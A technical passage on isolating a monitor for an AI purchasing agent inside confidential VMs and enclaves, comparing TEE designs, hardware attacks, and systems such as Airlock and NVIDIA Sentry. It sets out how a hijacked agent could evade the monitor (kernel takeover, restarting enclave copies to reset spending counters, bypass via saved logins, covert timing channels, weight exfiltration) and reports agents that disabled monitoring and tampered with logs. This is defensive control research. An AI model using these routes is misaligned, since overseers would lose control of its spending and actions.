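6. When the host needs the processor, for example to handle a network packet, the chip saves the monitor's registers in protected memory and wipes them before any host code runs.
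7. The monitor sends and receives data through separate shared pages, which the host can read and change.

Without the ownership table, encryption would not stop a host from rearranging the monitor's pages, because the host normally decides which physical page appears at which address. Suppose one of the monitor's pages holds the counter and another holds only zeros. A hostile host could swap the two in its page tables without decrypting anything, and the monitor would read a total of zero. The ownership table lets the processor detect that the page doesn't belong at that address.

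### Four designs compared

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single process. The developer splits the program and puts the sensitive part in the enclave. The other three designs protect a whole virtual machine, so existing software runs with few changes, but the customer must also trust the virtual machine's own kernel.

Confidential virtual machine designs also differ in what manages the protected pages. In Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a software module signed by Intel runs in a special processor mode and controls the page tables for private memory. AMD's SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor keep its page tables but checks them against the ownership table, while a small separate processor on the chip handles the keys. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) assigns each page to one of four "worlds", and a program called the Realm Management Monitor manages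 the protected virtual machines in one of them.

| Design | What it isolates | What the customer must trust | Memory integrity | Memory freshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX on older PCs | Part of a process | The processor and its microcode, Intel's own enclaves | Against software and tampering with memory chips | Against both |
| SGX on servers | Part of a process | The same | Against software | Against software |
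| TDX | A virtual machine | The processor, Intel's module and enclaves, the guest kernel | Against software; an optional 28-bit check on each memory block detects some tampering | Against software |
| SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | The processor, AMD's security processor and firmware, the guest kernel | Against software | Against software |
| CCA | A virtual machine | The processor, its most privileged firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, the guest kernel | Against software; the chip maker decides on the rest | Against software; the chip maker decides on the rest |

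"Against software" means that the ownership table stops hostile programs from writing to the page at all. Someone with a device on the wires to the memory chips doesn't go through that table, so only the encryption is left. On the Intel and AMD servers, the ciphertext *C* of a block depends on nothing but the key *K*, the address *a* and the data *P*:

> *C* = E_K(*a*, *P*).

If someone records the counter's ciphertext this morning and later writes it back to the same address, it decrypts correctly to this morning's value. The same value at the same address also always produces the same ciphertext. If the monitor keeps its stop flag in its own block, only two ciphertexts ever appear there, so an observer can tell when an employee sets the flag.

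SGX on older PCs prevented both by adding a version number *v* that rises with every write:

> *C* = E_K(*a*, *v*, *P*).

The version numbers themselves need protection, so SGX arranged them in a tree with its root inside the processor. The overhead grows with memory. With eight children per node and 64-byte blocks, a tree over 512 megabytes needs 8 levels, and one over a terabyte needs 12. A read may have to check every uncached level, and the tree takes up about a seventh as much memory as it protects. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that these protections were dropped from server chips to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

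None of the designs makes stored files fresh, so the monitor still needs a TPM's counter or an outside record for its spending total.

### How small the trusted code can be

Intel's microcode is hard to inspect because Intel doesn't document it. Sanctorum, a software layer that provides enclaves on several processors, gives a better idea of how much code that takes. Asanović and colleagues count 5,785 lines in the version for MIT's Sanctum processor, much of it a hash function, standard library code and code for starting the operating system. Without these, the processor-independent part has 1,011 lines of C, about a tenth of the size of the seL4 microkernel.

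Sanctorum stays small by leaving most decisions to the untrusted operating system and only checking them. It records one owner for each processor core and memory region. When a region changes owners, the current owner gives it up, Sanctorum wipes it, and then the new owner accepts it. The operating system chooses which enclave gets the region, but it can't give the same region to two owners or pass it on with a signing key still inside.

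Sanctorum also relies on hardware, which the count excludes. The processor must reserve its highest privilege level for Sanctorum and stop devices from writing to protected memory. Sanctum also divides its shared cache between owners, which closes many timing channels, but the Keystone version for standard RISC-V processors didn't divide the cache. Neither version protects against someone who tampers with the memory chips. Asanović and colleagues based the code on a formally verified specification but didn't verify the code itself.

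They also assume that the program inside the enclave is trustworthy. The program can write to memory it shares with the operating system, and Sanctorum relies on it not to put secrets there. That assumption is fair for a payment monitor of a few hundred lines, but not for an AI workload, which is the program the protected state has to be kept from.

### The whole agent inside

Companies that sell private AI services put the model and the software around it inside the boundary. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes this design for WhatsApp. The design suits its purpose because users worry that Meta might read their messages.

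For the purchasing agent's company, this placement leaves the counter exposed to a workload that takes over the guest kernel, because the processor's ownership table lists the same owner for every page of the virtual machine.

SEV-SNP offers four privilege levels inside one virtual machine and can deny the lower levels access to chosen memory pages. A monitor at the top level could therefore keep its counter out of reach of a guest kernel that the workload controls. This requires software written for that level, and a bug in the interface between levels could undo the separation. Intel and Arm have added comparable features.

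The boundary also doesn't stop the workload from sending data out. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a fellowship project at the AI safety institute MIRI, describes a user who runs an agent in a TEE at Amazon and checks the attestation. The agent gets its answers from Anthropic's Claude over the network, so Anthropic receives every prompt even though the hardware works as designed.

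A confidential virtual machine also hides the agent from outside observers. Kairos, which monitors a coding agent from the host, needs to read the files and web requests that leave the virtual machine. If the agent's virtual machine encrypts all of that against the host, Kairos can read only ciphertext. In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz discusses a similar drawback in a chat service, where the shielding makes it harder for people to review flagged conversations, but he thinks Meta made the right choice. That may well be true for users' private chats, but a company that suspects its own agent wants to be able to inspect what the agent is doing.

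### Only the monitor inside

The company could instead put the monitor, the counter and the signing key in an SGX enclave on the agent's machine and leave the agent outside. If the workload takes over the kernel, it still can't read the key or change the counter in memory. It now has the powers of the host, though, and the host is the attacker SGX was designed to defend against.

One of these powers is to start the enclave more than once. SGX lets an enclave seal its key so that any copy of the same program on the same chip can recover it. The workload can therefore start *m* copies of the monitor from this morning's file, each with its own counter at zero, and spend up to

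> 500 × *m* euros

in a day. Every copy is the genuine program and would pass attestation. To prevent this, each copy has to raise the TPM's counter before it signs and check that the number is exactly one higher than after its own last payment. If a second copy has raised it in the meantime, the monitor refuses. The exchange with the TPM also needs authentication, because the messages pass through a kernel that the workload controls.

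Even a single well-protected copy checks only the requests that reach it. If the agent pays through an employee's saved login to the bank's website, the enclave receives no request, and the counter correctly shows that the monitor has paid nothing today. In the graph of the system, the enclave removes the arrows that lead into the protected state but leaves the arrow from the agent to the bank.

Isolating a monitor therefore protects its state, but the monitor mediates the workload's actions only if every path from the workload to the protected effect passes through it. The company can achieve this for payments by keeping the only signing key in the enclave and having the bank refuse every unsigned payment, including any made through the website. As with a hardware security module, this doesn't cover sending emails or deleting files. Something outside the workload, such as a hypervisor or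 a firewall, has to block those paths. The company then depends on whoever runs it, which on a rented server may be the cloud provider that the enclave was meant to exclude.

### Where the shield has failed

Researchers have broken all the Intel and AMD designs at some point. The attacks matter to different degrees here because some need only a program running on the machine, while others need a person to physically tamper with the hardware.

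An ordinary program can carry out a few of these attacks. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack read the contents of SGX enclaves from the traces that speculative execution leaves in the cache. VMScape (2025), from ETH Zurich, let code in an ordinary virtual machine read the memory of the host program that manages that machine. It isn't an attack on TEEs, but it matters for a monitor on the host. Linux developers released a fix.

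A larger group of attacks requires control of the operating system or hypervisor. Plundervolt used software control of the processor's voltage to cause errors that exposed an enclave's keys. MIRI also cites CounterSEVeillance, which used the chip's performance counters to extract secrets from a protected virtual machine. CacheWarp made protected virtual machines on AMD servers read outdated data, breaking memory freshness without any equipment. RMPocalypse corrupted AMD's ownership table while the chip was setting it up.

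StackWarp, published in January 2026, let a hostile hypervisor disturb the execution of programs in AMD's protected machines. In February, Google and Intel reported that their joint review of TDX had found five vulnerabilities, which Intel fixed. One of them let a hostile host take over a protected machine during a move between servers.

An attacker with physical access can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module. Three studies from 2025 did this at low cost. Researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, and a group from Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap. According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), both attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon servers with the older DDR4 memory. The WireTap group then extended its method to the current DDR5 memory in the third study, also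 called TEE.fail.

| Attack | What the owner loses | Access the attacker needs | Equipment | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Secrets in SGX enclaves, including attestation keys | A program on the same machine | None | Intel updated its microcode |
| Plundervolt (2019) | Keys in SGX enclaves | Administrator rights | None | Intel let owners lock the voltage controls |
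| CacheWarp (2023) | Freshness of memory in AMD's protected machines | Control of the hypervisor | None | AMD patched its third-generation server chips |
| RMPocalypse (2025) | SEV-SNP's integrity and reliable attestation | Control of the hypervisor | None | AMD issued firmware fixes |
| StackWarp (2026) | Correct execution in SEV-SNP machines | Control of the hypervisor | None | AMD updated its microcode |
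| Battering RAM (2025) | Memory contents on SGX, reliable attestation on SEV-SNP | Physical access and control of the host's software | About $50 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | An SGX attestation key | Physical access and control of the host's software | Under $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX, signing keys in an SEV-SNP machine | Physical access and control of the host's software | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

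DDRop, the 2026 device that discards writes to memory, belongs with the last three rows.

The rows that apply to the workload depend on where the company puts the monitor. If the agent is in a virtual machine and the monitor is outside it, the agent is an ordinary program and can use few of the attacks unless it escapes. If the monitor is an enclave under a kernel that the agent can take over, the agent can also use the attacks that need administrator rights. The agent can't carry out the physical attacks without an accomplice. But TEE.fail also required changes to the operating system's kernel, which a hostile workload could make while someone in the server room carried out the physical part.

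### What an extracted attestation key allows

Losing an attestation key is worse than losing the contents of one machine. Chuang and colleagues could use a key from a genuine, fully updated Intel server to sign reports for software that ran with no protection. They applied this to BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system, where a dishonest operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for a language-model application running outside any TEE by presenting a report from another computer's graphics processor as their own.

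Suppose the purchasing agent's company has a key server that accepts any genuine Intel chip with the right measurements. Someone who has extracted a key from a second-hand server can use it to forge a report with those measurements and receive the bank signing key in plaintext. Keeping the company's own machine in a locked room doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never has to go near it.

Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors the customer knows are in a safe place, or checking that the machine is in a secure data centre. A small company that keeps a list of its own chips would be fairly well protected against keys from other chips. The researchers don't expect a fix for existing hardware, because Intel told them that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption.

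AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel takes the same position. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a defence of the technology written for cryptocurrency developers, also points out that the security models for these products never covered physical access.

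The makers' documents support this. But many customers buy the hardware to avoid trusting the operator, who has physical access to the machines. The Confidential Computing Consortium's own analysis listed monitoring the wires between chips among the attacks to cover, so customers had some reason to expect more protection than the makers promised. Earlier estimates put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but a hobbyist can now build it for under $1,000 with parts from second-hand marketplaces.

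### The dispute over relying on it

A draft that the US standards institute NIST published for comment in May 2026 supports confidential computing. In it, Bartock and colleagues, one of them from Intel, describe a prototype that runs an encrypted AI model on sample health data in a TDX virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud. A key service releases the decryption key only after attestation. They expect confidential computing to play "a pivotal role" in cloud security, but they claim only that the key stays hidden "under normal operation" and that the protection against privileged software applies when the platform is patched and attested.

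Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from machines that were also patched and attested. A customer can therefore meet both conditions and still lose the key to someone with physical access. This doesn't refute the draft's claim, which concerns privileged software, not people with interposers.

The prototype's design also treats the AI workload as trusted. The workload's settings file contains the administrator name and password of the key service. Bartock and colleagues warn that real systems shouldn't store secrets this way and say they did it to keep the demonstration simple. The shortcut is fairly harmless with a fixed model that reads health records, but a hostile agent in the same place could log in to the key service as its administrator.

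Most criticism concerns users of private messaging. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, notes that end-to-end encryption helps give users mathematical guarantees that the messaging company can't read their messages. Portnoy and Klosowski are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the phone, but they doubt that TEEs solve the problem when the work moves to a company's server.

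The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, says such a service must guarantee three things together: that data can't leave the machine, that the software is what the user expects, and that the user can verify this remotely. The first guarantee depends on the second because software inside the boundary can send out any data it can read.

*AI Assistants*, an article on AI and encrypted messaging, describes a purely mathematical alternative, fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it and is as confidential as end-to-end encryption. It is far too slow for current AI models, so the practical comparison is between a TEE and an ordinary server, where the operator can read everything. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that TEEs only shift trust from the cloud provider to a chip maker such as Intel. That still seems a gain for a customer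 who trusts the chip maker more.

Early results from the market are hard to interpret. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports on a campaign that planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. Afterwards OpenRouter, which distributes requests among AI providers, disconnected three providers. One was apparently Phala, which runs only TEE-based services. TEE providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so one of three disconnections is more than their share, but three cases are too few to estimate a rate. The use of a secret shows only that someone obtained the prompt, which could have leaked before reaching the protected machine. Miller adds that OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference.

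Researchers on AI governance ask whether the same hardware could let an inspector verify that a data centre follows an international agreement. MIRI's fellowship project finds the idea promising, partly because private AI services already give companies a commercial reason to make their systems auditable. But the threat model for this use is much harsher, because the inspected party owns the building and could physically attack the hardware, and a government might pressure the chip maker. Whoever can certify a chip's key can in principle produce valid reports without having the chip.

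The project also runs into the gap between isolation and mediation at a far larger scale. An inspector can verify that one virtual machine runs an approved model with all its monitoring. The host can start a second virtual machine beside it with no monitoring, and since the two are isolated from each other, neither can report on the other. In MIRI's example, a data centre has 10,000 AI chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and it hides 1% of its capacity. The hidden part reaches 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, after

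> 10²⁴ / (100 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds,

or about 116 days. MIRI suggests looking for the missing capacity from outside, with measurements of power and network traffic, surprise tests of what is in a chip's memory, and recomputation of randomly chosen jobs. It classes this accounting among the problems that don't yet have a settled design.

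## Running the monitor in a separate confidential virtual machine

A monitor that shares a confidential virtual machine with the agent is usually only as safe as that machine's kernel. If the monitor runs in its own confidential virtual machine, the processor records a different owner for the monitor's memory. An agent that takes over every program in its own machine, including the kernel, still cannot write to the counter or the payee list.

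### Separate compromise domains

A compromise domain is a set of components that are all compromised when an attacker takes over one of them. The aim is to leave the agent, its tools and its kernel in one domain and put the rules, counter, credentials and log in another. The log belongs in the second domain because, as Abdollahi and colleagues note, audits of recent incidents found that some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs to conceal their actions.

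OpenShell is open-source software for running agents. NVIDIA describes it as adding security in the environment rather than in the model. Its gateway receives the user's instructions, policies and credentials. Each agent has a supervisor that decides which network connections to allow. A broker starts the agent, intercepts its network calls with seccomp and restricts its file access with Landlock. The compute driver sets up the agent's sandbox and blocks every network path out of it except the one to the supervisor.

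An installation might run the sandbox and the supervisor in two containers, but these share a kernel and so form one domain. Moving both into one confidential virtual machine keeps the cloud provider out but doesn't separate the sandbox from the supervisor.

### Removing the agent's other paths

Airlock, a November 2026 design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, runs OpenShell's two sides in separate confidential virtual machines. (It is unrelated to the component of the same name in Ciliberto and colleagues' work.) One machine runs the agent, its tools and the broker, and the other runs the gateway, supervisor and compute driver. Airlock uses Arm's CCA, and Abdollahi and colleagues modified CCA's firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, to connect the two machines as follows.

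1. The firmware hashes the starting contents of both machines.
2. Each machine gives the firmware a policy that identifies the other machine by its hash.
3. The firmware checks that the two policies agree and that the hashes match its own.
4. It gives both machines access to a shared region of memory, 32 megabytes in the tests, that nothing else can reach.
5. It removes any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host, and refuses all later requests to share more.

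Neither machine can change its policy afterwards, and the monitor's attestation report includes the policy, so an outsider can check the arrangement.

A confidential virtual machine normally reaches its disk and network through memory it shares with the host, so step 5 cuts the agent's machine off from both. Airlock replaces them with two virtual devices that work through the shared region, one for network connections and one for files. The monitor's machine serves both devices and stores the agent's operating system files.

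The virtual machines also need to signal each other when data is waiting. The host usually delivers these signals, which lets it observe or forge them. Airlock adds a firmware call that delivers them directly, which reduced the median round-trip time from 38.5 to 9.9 microseconds.

### One connection from start to finish

Suppose the purchasing agent tries to check prices with an approved stationer whose web service requires an access key. The agent has only a fake key.

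1. The agent program tries to connect to the stationer's server. The broker intercepts the call.
2. The agent's kernel writes the broker's message into the shared region and signals the monitor's machine.
3. The supervisor compares the destination and the type of web request with the network policy. If the policy doesn't allow them, the attempt ends here.
4. A program on the monitor's machine records the connection's destination, adds the hash of the previous record and sends the result to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones.
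5. A gate holds the connection until the ledger returns a signed receipt.
6. The monitor's machine opens the connection through its own network card. The supervisor replaces the fake key with the real one and sends the request.
7. The supervisor passes the stationer's reply back through the shared region.

A hijacked agent that controls its kernel can shut down the broker and write anything into the shared region. It still has to pass the check in step 3, because the supervisor treats everything from the agent's machine as untrusted. If the agent found another route to the internet, it would have only the fake key. The real key can still leak if the stationer's server repeats the request in its reply. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with keys that work only on one connection, or with signatures.

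The network policy covers destinations and request types, so it doesn't add up payments. To enforce the 500-euro limit, the company would have to run its own payment monitor in the second machine and let the agent send it requests.

### What the ledger preserves

The gate waits for a receipt before letting a connection out because a connection can't be undone once it has left the machine. File accesses don't wait for a receipt; the program records them as they happen and sends the records to the ledger in batches, every two seconds by default. Unencrypted web requests and internet address lookups don't wait either.

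If an attacker later takes over the monitor's machine as well, they can add false entries to the ledger but can't rewrite earlier ones. They can hide only the last few seconds of activity that didn't have to wait. The program sends an entry every ten seconds even when nothing is happening, so an inspector can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

An attacker might also try to start a false log with a copy of a genuine attestation report. This fails because the report contains a hash identifying the key used to write to the ledger, and entries written with any other key won't match that hash.

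The records would show that the monitor's machine contacted the bank at 14:05 but not that it paid 120 euros, so the payment monitor would have to record amounts itself. Each ledger entry holds at most 8 kilobytes. If a batch is larger, the entry contains only a count of the records that didn't fit, and an attacker who controls the monitor's machine can delete those records from its disk.

### The cost of a second machine

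No commercial CCA processor was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues used an emulator to check that Airlock works and measured its speed on a small development board that imitates CCA in software. The timings are therefore estimates, and the tests can't show how well real CCA hardware would isolate the two machines from each other.

They gave an agent 12 tasks, each six times per configuration, and compared Airlock with OpenShell running entirely in one confidential virtual machine.

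| Measure | One machine | Two machines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Mean time per task with the ledger | – | 95.0 s | +11% |
| Local system time per task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Local system time, network-heavy tasks | 16.5 s | 25.9 s | +57% |
| Round trip of a 64-byte message | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs | −12% |
| Round trip of a 256-kilobyte message | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs | +118% |
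| Socket throughput | – | – | −51 to −70% |

Local system time, which excludes waiting for the model and remote tools, rose by a third. A user would notice a much smaller slowdown because the model accounts for over 70% of the total time. With the ledger, each new encrypted connection waits 259 milliseconds on average. A task opens 14.6 connections, mostly to reach the model, so the wait adds about 3.8 seconds.

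The 7% figure is uncertain because the model doesn't take the same number of steps each time. On disk-heavy tasks, Airlock appeared 4% faster than a single machine, but the model also took fewer steps, 7.7 on average instead of 8.7. Local system time per step, which rose by 28%, is probably a better measure of Airlock's own overhead. The researchers didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct. They argued for Airlock's security by analyzing its design, and used the experiments to test function and speed.

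### Airlock and the seven obligations

| Obligation | What Airlock provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive state | Rules, real keys and the log stay in the monitor's machine | Physical attacks on the hardware |
| Complete mediation | The agent's machine has no usable disk or network card of its own | Some covert channels; harmful use of permitted services |
| Authenticated change | New policies arrive through the gateway, on the monitor's side | Airlock assumes that the user's connection to the gateway is secure |
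| Freshness | Ledger entries identify the start-up they belong to | The host may restore old copies of stored files |
| Safe interface | Two devices, and no connections opened from the agent's side | The code behind the devices must handle hostile input correctly |
| Checkable evidence | Attestation covers the monitor, the agent's machine and their link | An attacker may have taken over the software since it started |
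| Defined failure | No new encrypted connection without a receipt | The host can delay or stop either machine |

Airlock doesn't protect stored data from rollback, but Abdollahi and colleagues also built a version with ShieldFS, a file system that registers each saved state with an outside service. On their board, ShieldFS slowed large reads from 112 to 14 megabytes per second, mainly because the board has no encryption circuits. The slowdown would hardly affect a counter of a few bytes.

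If the host stops the monitor's virtual machine, the agent also loses network access, so the company loses service but no money. The company would still need expiring payment permissions to protect against a host that delays an employee's stop command.

Some covert channels remain even though the two machines share no memory with the host. The agent's machine still has to hand control to the host when it reads certain settings of its virtual devices. A hijacked agent could signal to a dishonest host through the timing or values of these accesses. For example, a price below 10,000 euros, counted in cents, has a million possible values, so it fits in 20 bits. At one bit per access, the agent could send it in 20 accesses.

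Some file permissions on the monitor's machine apply only to particular user accounts, and the machine relies on the agent's kernel to identify the account making each request. An agent that controls this kernel can claim to be any user, including the administrator. It is still bound by the rules for the account it names, but it can evade restrictions that apply only to its own account. The company should therefore keep the payee list entirely outside the folders that the monitor's machine shares with the agent.

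Airlock also can't detect the purpose of a permitted action, so the ledger would record a leak through the company's mail service as a permitted connection.

### A second full kernel

Airlock could be criticised for protecting one Linux kernel with another. Both machines run version 6.12, and the monitor's copy is part of the trusted computing base, along with the supervisor, the file server and the firmware. Airlock adds about 8,800 lines of code to the monitor's machine, which is small compared with the kernel.

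The monitor's kernel also handles hostile input directly. By default, one of its threads reads the network data that the agent's machine leaves in the shared region, because this was faster on the board than using an ordinary program. An agent that found a bug in this code could take over the kernel without first breaking into a program on the monitor's machine. Shared memory also exposes the code to the same kind of race as seccomp, so it has to copy each value before checking it.

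Abdollahi and colleagues answer that the agent has far fewer ways to reach the second kernel. It can't start programs there or make arbitrary system calls, as it can on its own kernel. It can only send network data and file requests, although the file server turns permitted requests into system calls on one folder. The supervisor and compute driver open connections to the agent's side and never accept any from it. Airlock can also process the network data in an ordinary program, and an attacker would then probably need a second bug to reach the kernel. If an attacker compromises the second machine, the ledger still holds the earlier history.

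These answers make a successful attack less likely, but they don't make the monitor's machine small enough to analyse completely, which was Anderson's third condition. A company that only needs to protect payments could go further and run a small payment monitor on a kernel such as seL4, but it would have to give up Airlock's file service or run it in a third machine.

### Two domains inside one confidential virtual machine

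Hecate uses the privilege levels of AMD's SEV-SNP to run an unmodified operating system under a trusted hypervisor, both inside the same protected machine. The hypervisor can filter network traffic and check the integrity of the kernel above it. VeriSMo, a formally verified security module for SEV-SNP, covers code integrity, measurement of running software and secrets. Intel's TD partitioning similarly lets a trusted monitor run other virtual machines inside one protected machine.

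A payment monitor at the top privilege level could inspect the agent's memory, which Airlock's monitor can't do. It also needs no change to the manufacturer's firmware. Moving Airlock to Intel's TDX would require Intel to add functions to its module, and Abdollahi and colleagues expect a move to AMD's design to be harder still. They suggest using privilege levels there instead.

The approach has limits for larger systems. Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sharing is caring* that the number of compartments is small and often fixed, with TDX allowing one for the monitor and three others. The components also need a second round of attestation because the processor's report doesn't cover them separately. The system's security depends on the monitor being correct, so a verified module such as VeriSMo is attractive.

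### Groups of machines with attestable links

The policies that connect Airlock's two machines come from MICA, which Al Sadi and colleagues describe. MICA is for services built from several confidential virtual machines whose owners don't trust one another. Ordinary attestation identifies the software in each machine but not where the machine may send data.

Suppose the purchasing agent sends a confidential price to a forecasting model in another company's protected machine. Even if the agent's machine shares no memory with the host, the forecasting machine might share some and could pass the price on. MICA's policies can restrict the other machine's links as well as the agent's own, and the firmware activates a link only if the policies on both sides are compatible. This is close to following the arrows in a graph of the system before it starts, but the firmware checks only direct channels,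 not influence through timing.

A company that knows every component can specify the whole group in advance and release its secrets only after the group passes attestation. If it can't predict what software the agent will run, it can require all the agent's traffic to pass through one trusted machine, as Airlock does.

MICA adds 7% to the trusted computing base. Setting up the policies takes about 1.5 seconds. Attesting a group of two machines takes 246 milliseconds, and a group of three takes 598. The machines then exchange messages without further involvement from MICA, up to 14.5 times faster than by encrypting them and sending them through memory that the host can read. Al Sadi and colleagues also used a CCA prototype, so these figures call for the same caution as Airlock's.

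### One isolation layer on different processors

Tyche, a small monitor from researchers at EPFL and Microsoft, offers the same separation without relying on one manufacturer's confidential computing features. It runs below the operating system and lets any program divide its memory into domains, share parts of it and obtain a report of who has access to what. It tracks this access with capabilities.

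On Intel processors, Tyche enforces the divisions with the page tables made for virtual machines. On RISC-V, it uses physical memory protection, a small set of registers that define contiguous ranges of addresses. Developers can use the same interface on both, which suggests that a boundary's design needn't depend on a particular processor.

The limits differ, though, because a page table can describe thousands of scattered pages, while 16 registers can't describe a domain made up of 20 separate pieces. A division of memory that works on an Intel server may therefore fail on a RISC-V chip unless the developer arranges it differently. Neither mechanism encrypts memory, so someone who probes the memory chips could read the signing key. Tyche's port shows that the interface can work on different processors, but the company would still have to check the protection on each one.

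### A separate network processor

The monitor can also run on different hardware in the same server. NVIDIA's BlueField-4 is a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor and memory. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes Sentry, software for this card that monitors agents and enforces access policies. The agents run under OpenShell on the server's main processor, and the card sits on the server's only path to the AI model. Sentry's gateway decrypts the agents' traffic, checks each request against fixed rules and can use AI models to look for unusual behaviour.

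NVIDIA says the card's controls keep working if an attacker takes over the host. This is plausible because the host's kernel doesn't run the card's software, so an agent that takes over that kernel doesn't automatically control the monitor. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary. NVIDIA claims this takes milliseconds, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* found few details to support the figure. The same article says Sentry is available only on NVIDIA's own servers.

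Argus, another part of Sentry, reads the server's memory from the card to find out what the agent is doing. NVIDIA says Argus takes information only from the kernel's records. An agent that controls the kernel could presumably falsify those records, so Argus is better at detecting an attack in progress than at establishing afterwards what happened. Argus also could not read the private memory of a confidential virtual machine unless that machine shared it.

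One principle of NVIDIA's agent safety platform, announced in September, is control of the path to the model (NVIDIA, 2026). Cutting that path keeps the agent from getting new instructions from its model, but a script the agent has already started can keep running. If the script can use a second network card on the server, it can send a signed payment order to the bank through that card. Abdollahi and colleagues consider running Airlock's checks on such a card in future. They note that the design would have to tie the card's policy to the agent's machine, protect the memory the two use to exchange data, and leave no other path around the checks.

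## Model weights and accelerator memory

The workload has to compute on the model weights, so no boundary can hide them from the code that runs the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes ways to hide them from the machine's operator.

### What can still be guaranteed

A boundary can hide the weights from the host and keep the agent from changing them. It can also ensure that the weights leave only through an exit that someone checks.

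The agent program never needs the weights themselves. Suppose the purchasing agent's company has fine-tuned an open 30-billion-parameter model on its past negotiations, so that a competitor could learn from the weights what prices the company accepts. If the inference server and the agent program run under the same account, a hijacked agent can copy or replace the weights file from its shell. If the server runs in its own virtual machine and accepts only prompts, the agent has no direct access to the file. It can still try to exploit a bug in the code that reads prompts, an attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic list among the ways to take over such a server.

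A narrow exit helps even then. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 60 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit network connection could carry away in 48 seconds. Now suppose the server can send out nothing but model replies, at 820 tokens a second. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2 bits, so a hijacked server that hides the weights in its replies needs at least

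> (60 × 10⁹ × 8) / (820 × 17.2) ≈ 3.4 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 13 months. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each would reduce this to just over three months, still long enough for someone to notice that the replies make no sense.

A thief may not need the exact weights, because someone who controls the agent can ask the model thousands of questions and train an imitation on the answers. Memory isolation doesn't prevent this, so the company would have to limit or monitor the questions.

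### Extending the boundary to a GPU

Large models run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic. Most are graphics processors (GPUs). A GPU has its own memory, and the weights reach it over a link that the host can observe. An ordinary confidential virtual machine's protection ends at that link. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends this protection to the GPU.

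1. The GPU starts in confidential mode and blocks the host's access to a protected region of its memory.
2. The GPU and its driver in the confidential virtual machine agree on session keys.
3. The main processor and the GPU each produce an attestation report, and the virtual machine sends both to a key server.
4. The key server releases the key to the weights only if both reports pass.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its private memory, encrypts them again with a session key and puts them in a buffer that the host can read.
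6. The GPU copies the ciphertext from the buffer and decrypts it into its protected region.

Prompts and replies cross the link in the same way. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of this mode, identified six types of data path between the virtual machine and the GPU, all of which need protection.

NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires the evidence for step 4 to be fresh and to cover the processor, the GPU, the virtual machine's software, its launch settings and the firmware. If anything doesn't match, the key server must refuse. The server also has to check that the processor and GPU reports come from the same computer, because Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from another computer's GPU.

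Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 doesn't, but its Blackwell successor, the B100, does. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights in Blackwell memory as plaintext behind access controls, because encryption would slow every memory access. The earlier study had no confidential B100 to test, so it seems wiser to plan for plaintext. The memory is in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker can't simply plug in an interposer as with an ordinary memory module, but a well-equipped laboratory might still be able to access it.

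### What confidential mode costs

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for one H100 on Google's cloud, calculated as a share of throughput in confidential mode. As a share of ordinary throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports much smaller losses on the newer B200 after the researchers tuned the software.

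| Set-up | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One H100, 7-billion-parameter model | 15.0% fewer tokens per second; first token 22% later |
| One H100, 30-billion-parameter model | 17.5% fewer tokens per second; first token 28% later |
| One B200, standard software | About 35 to 39% |
| One B200, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, tuned software | About 3% |
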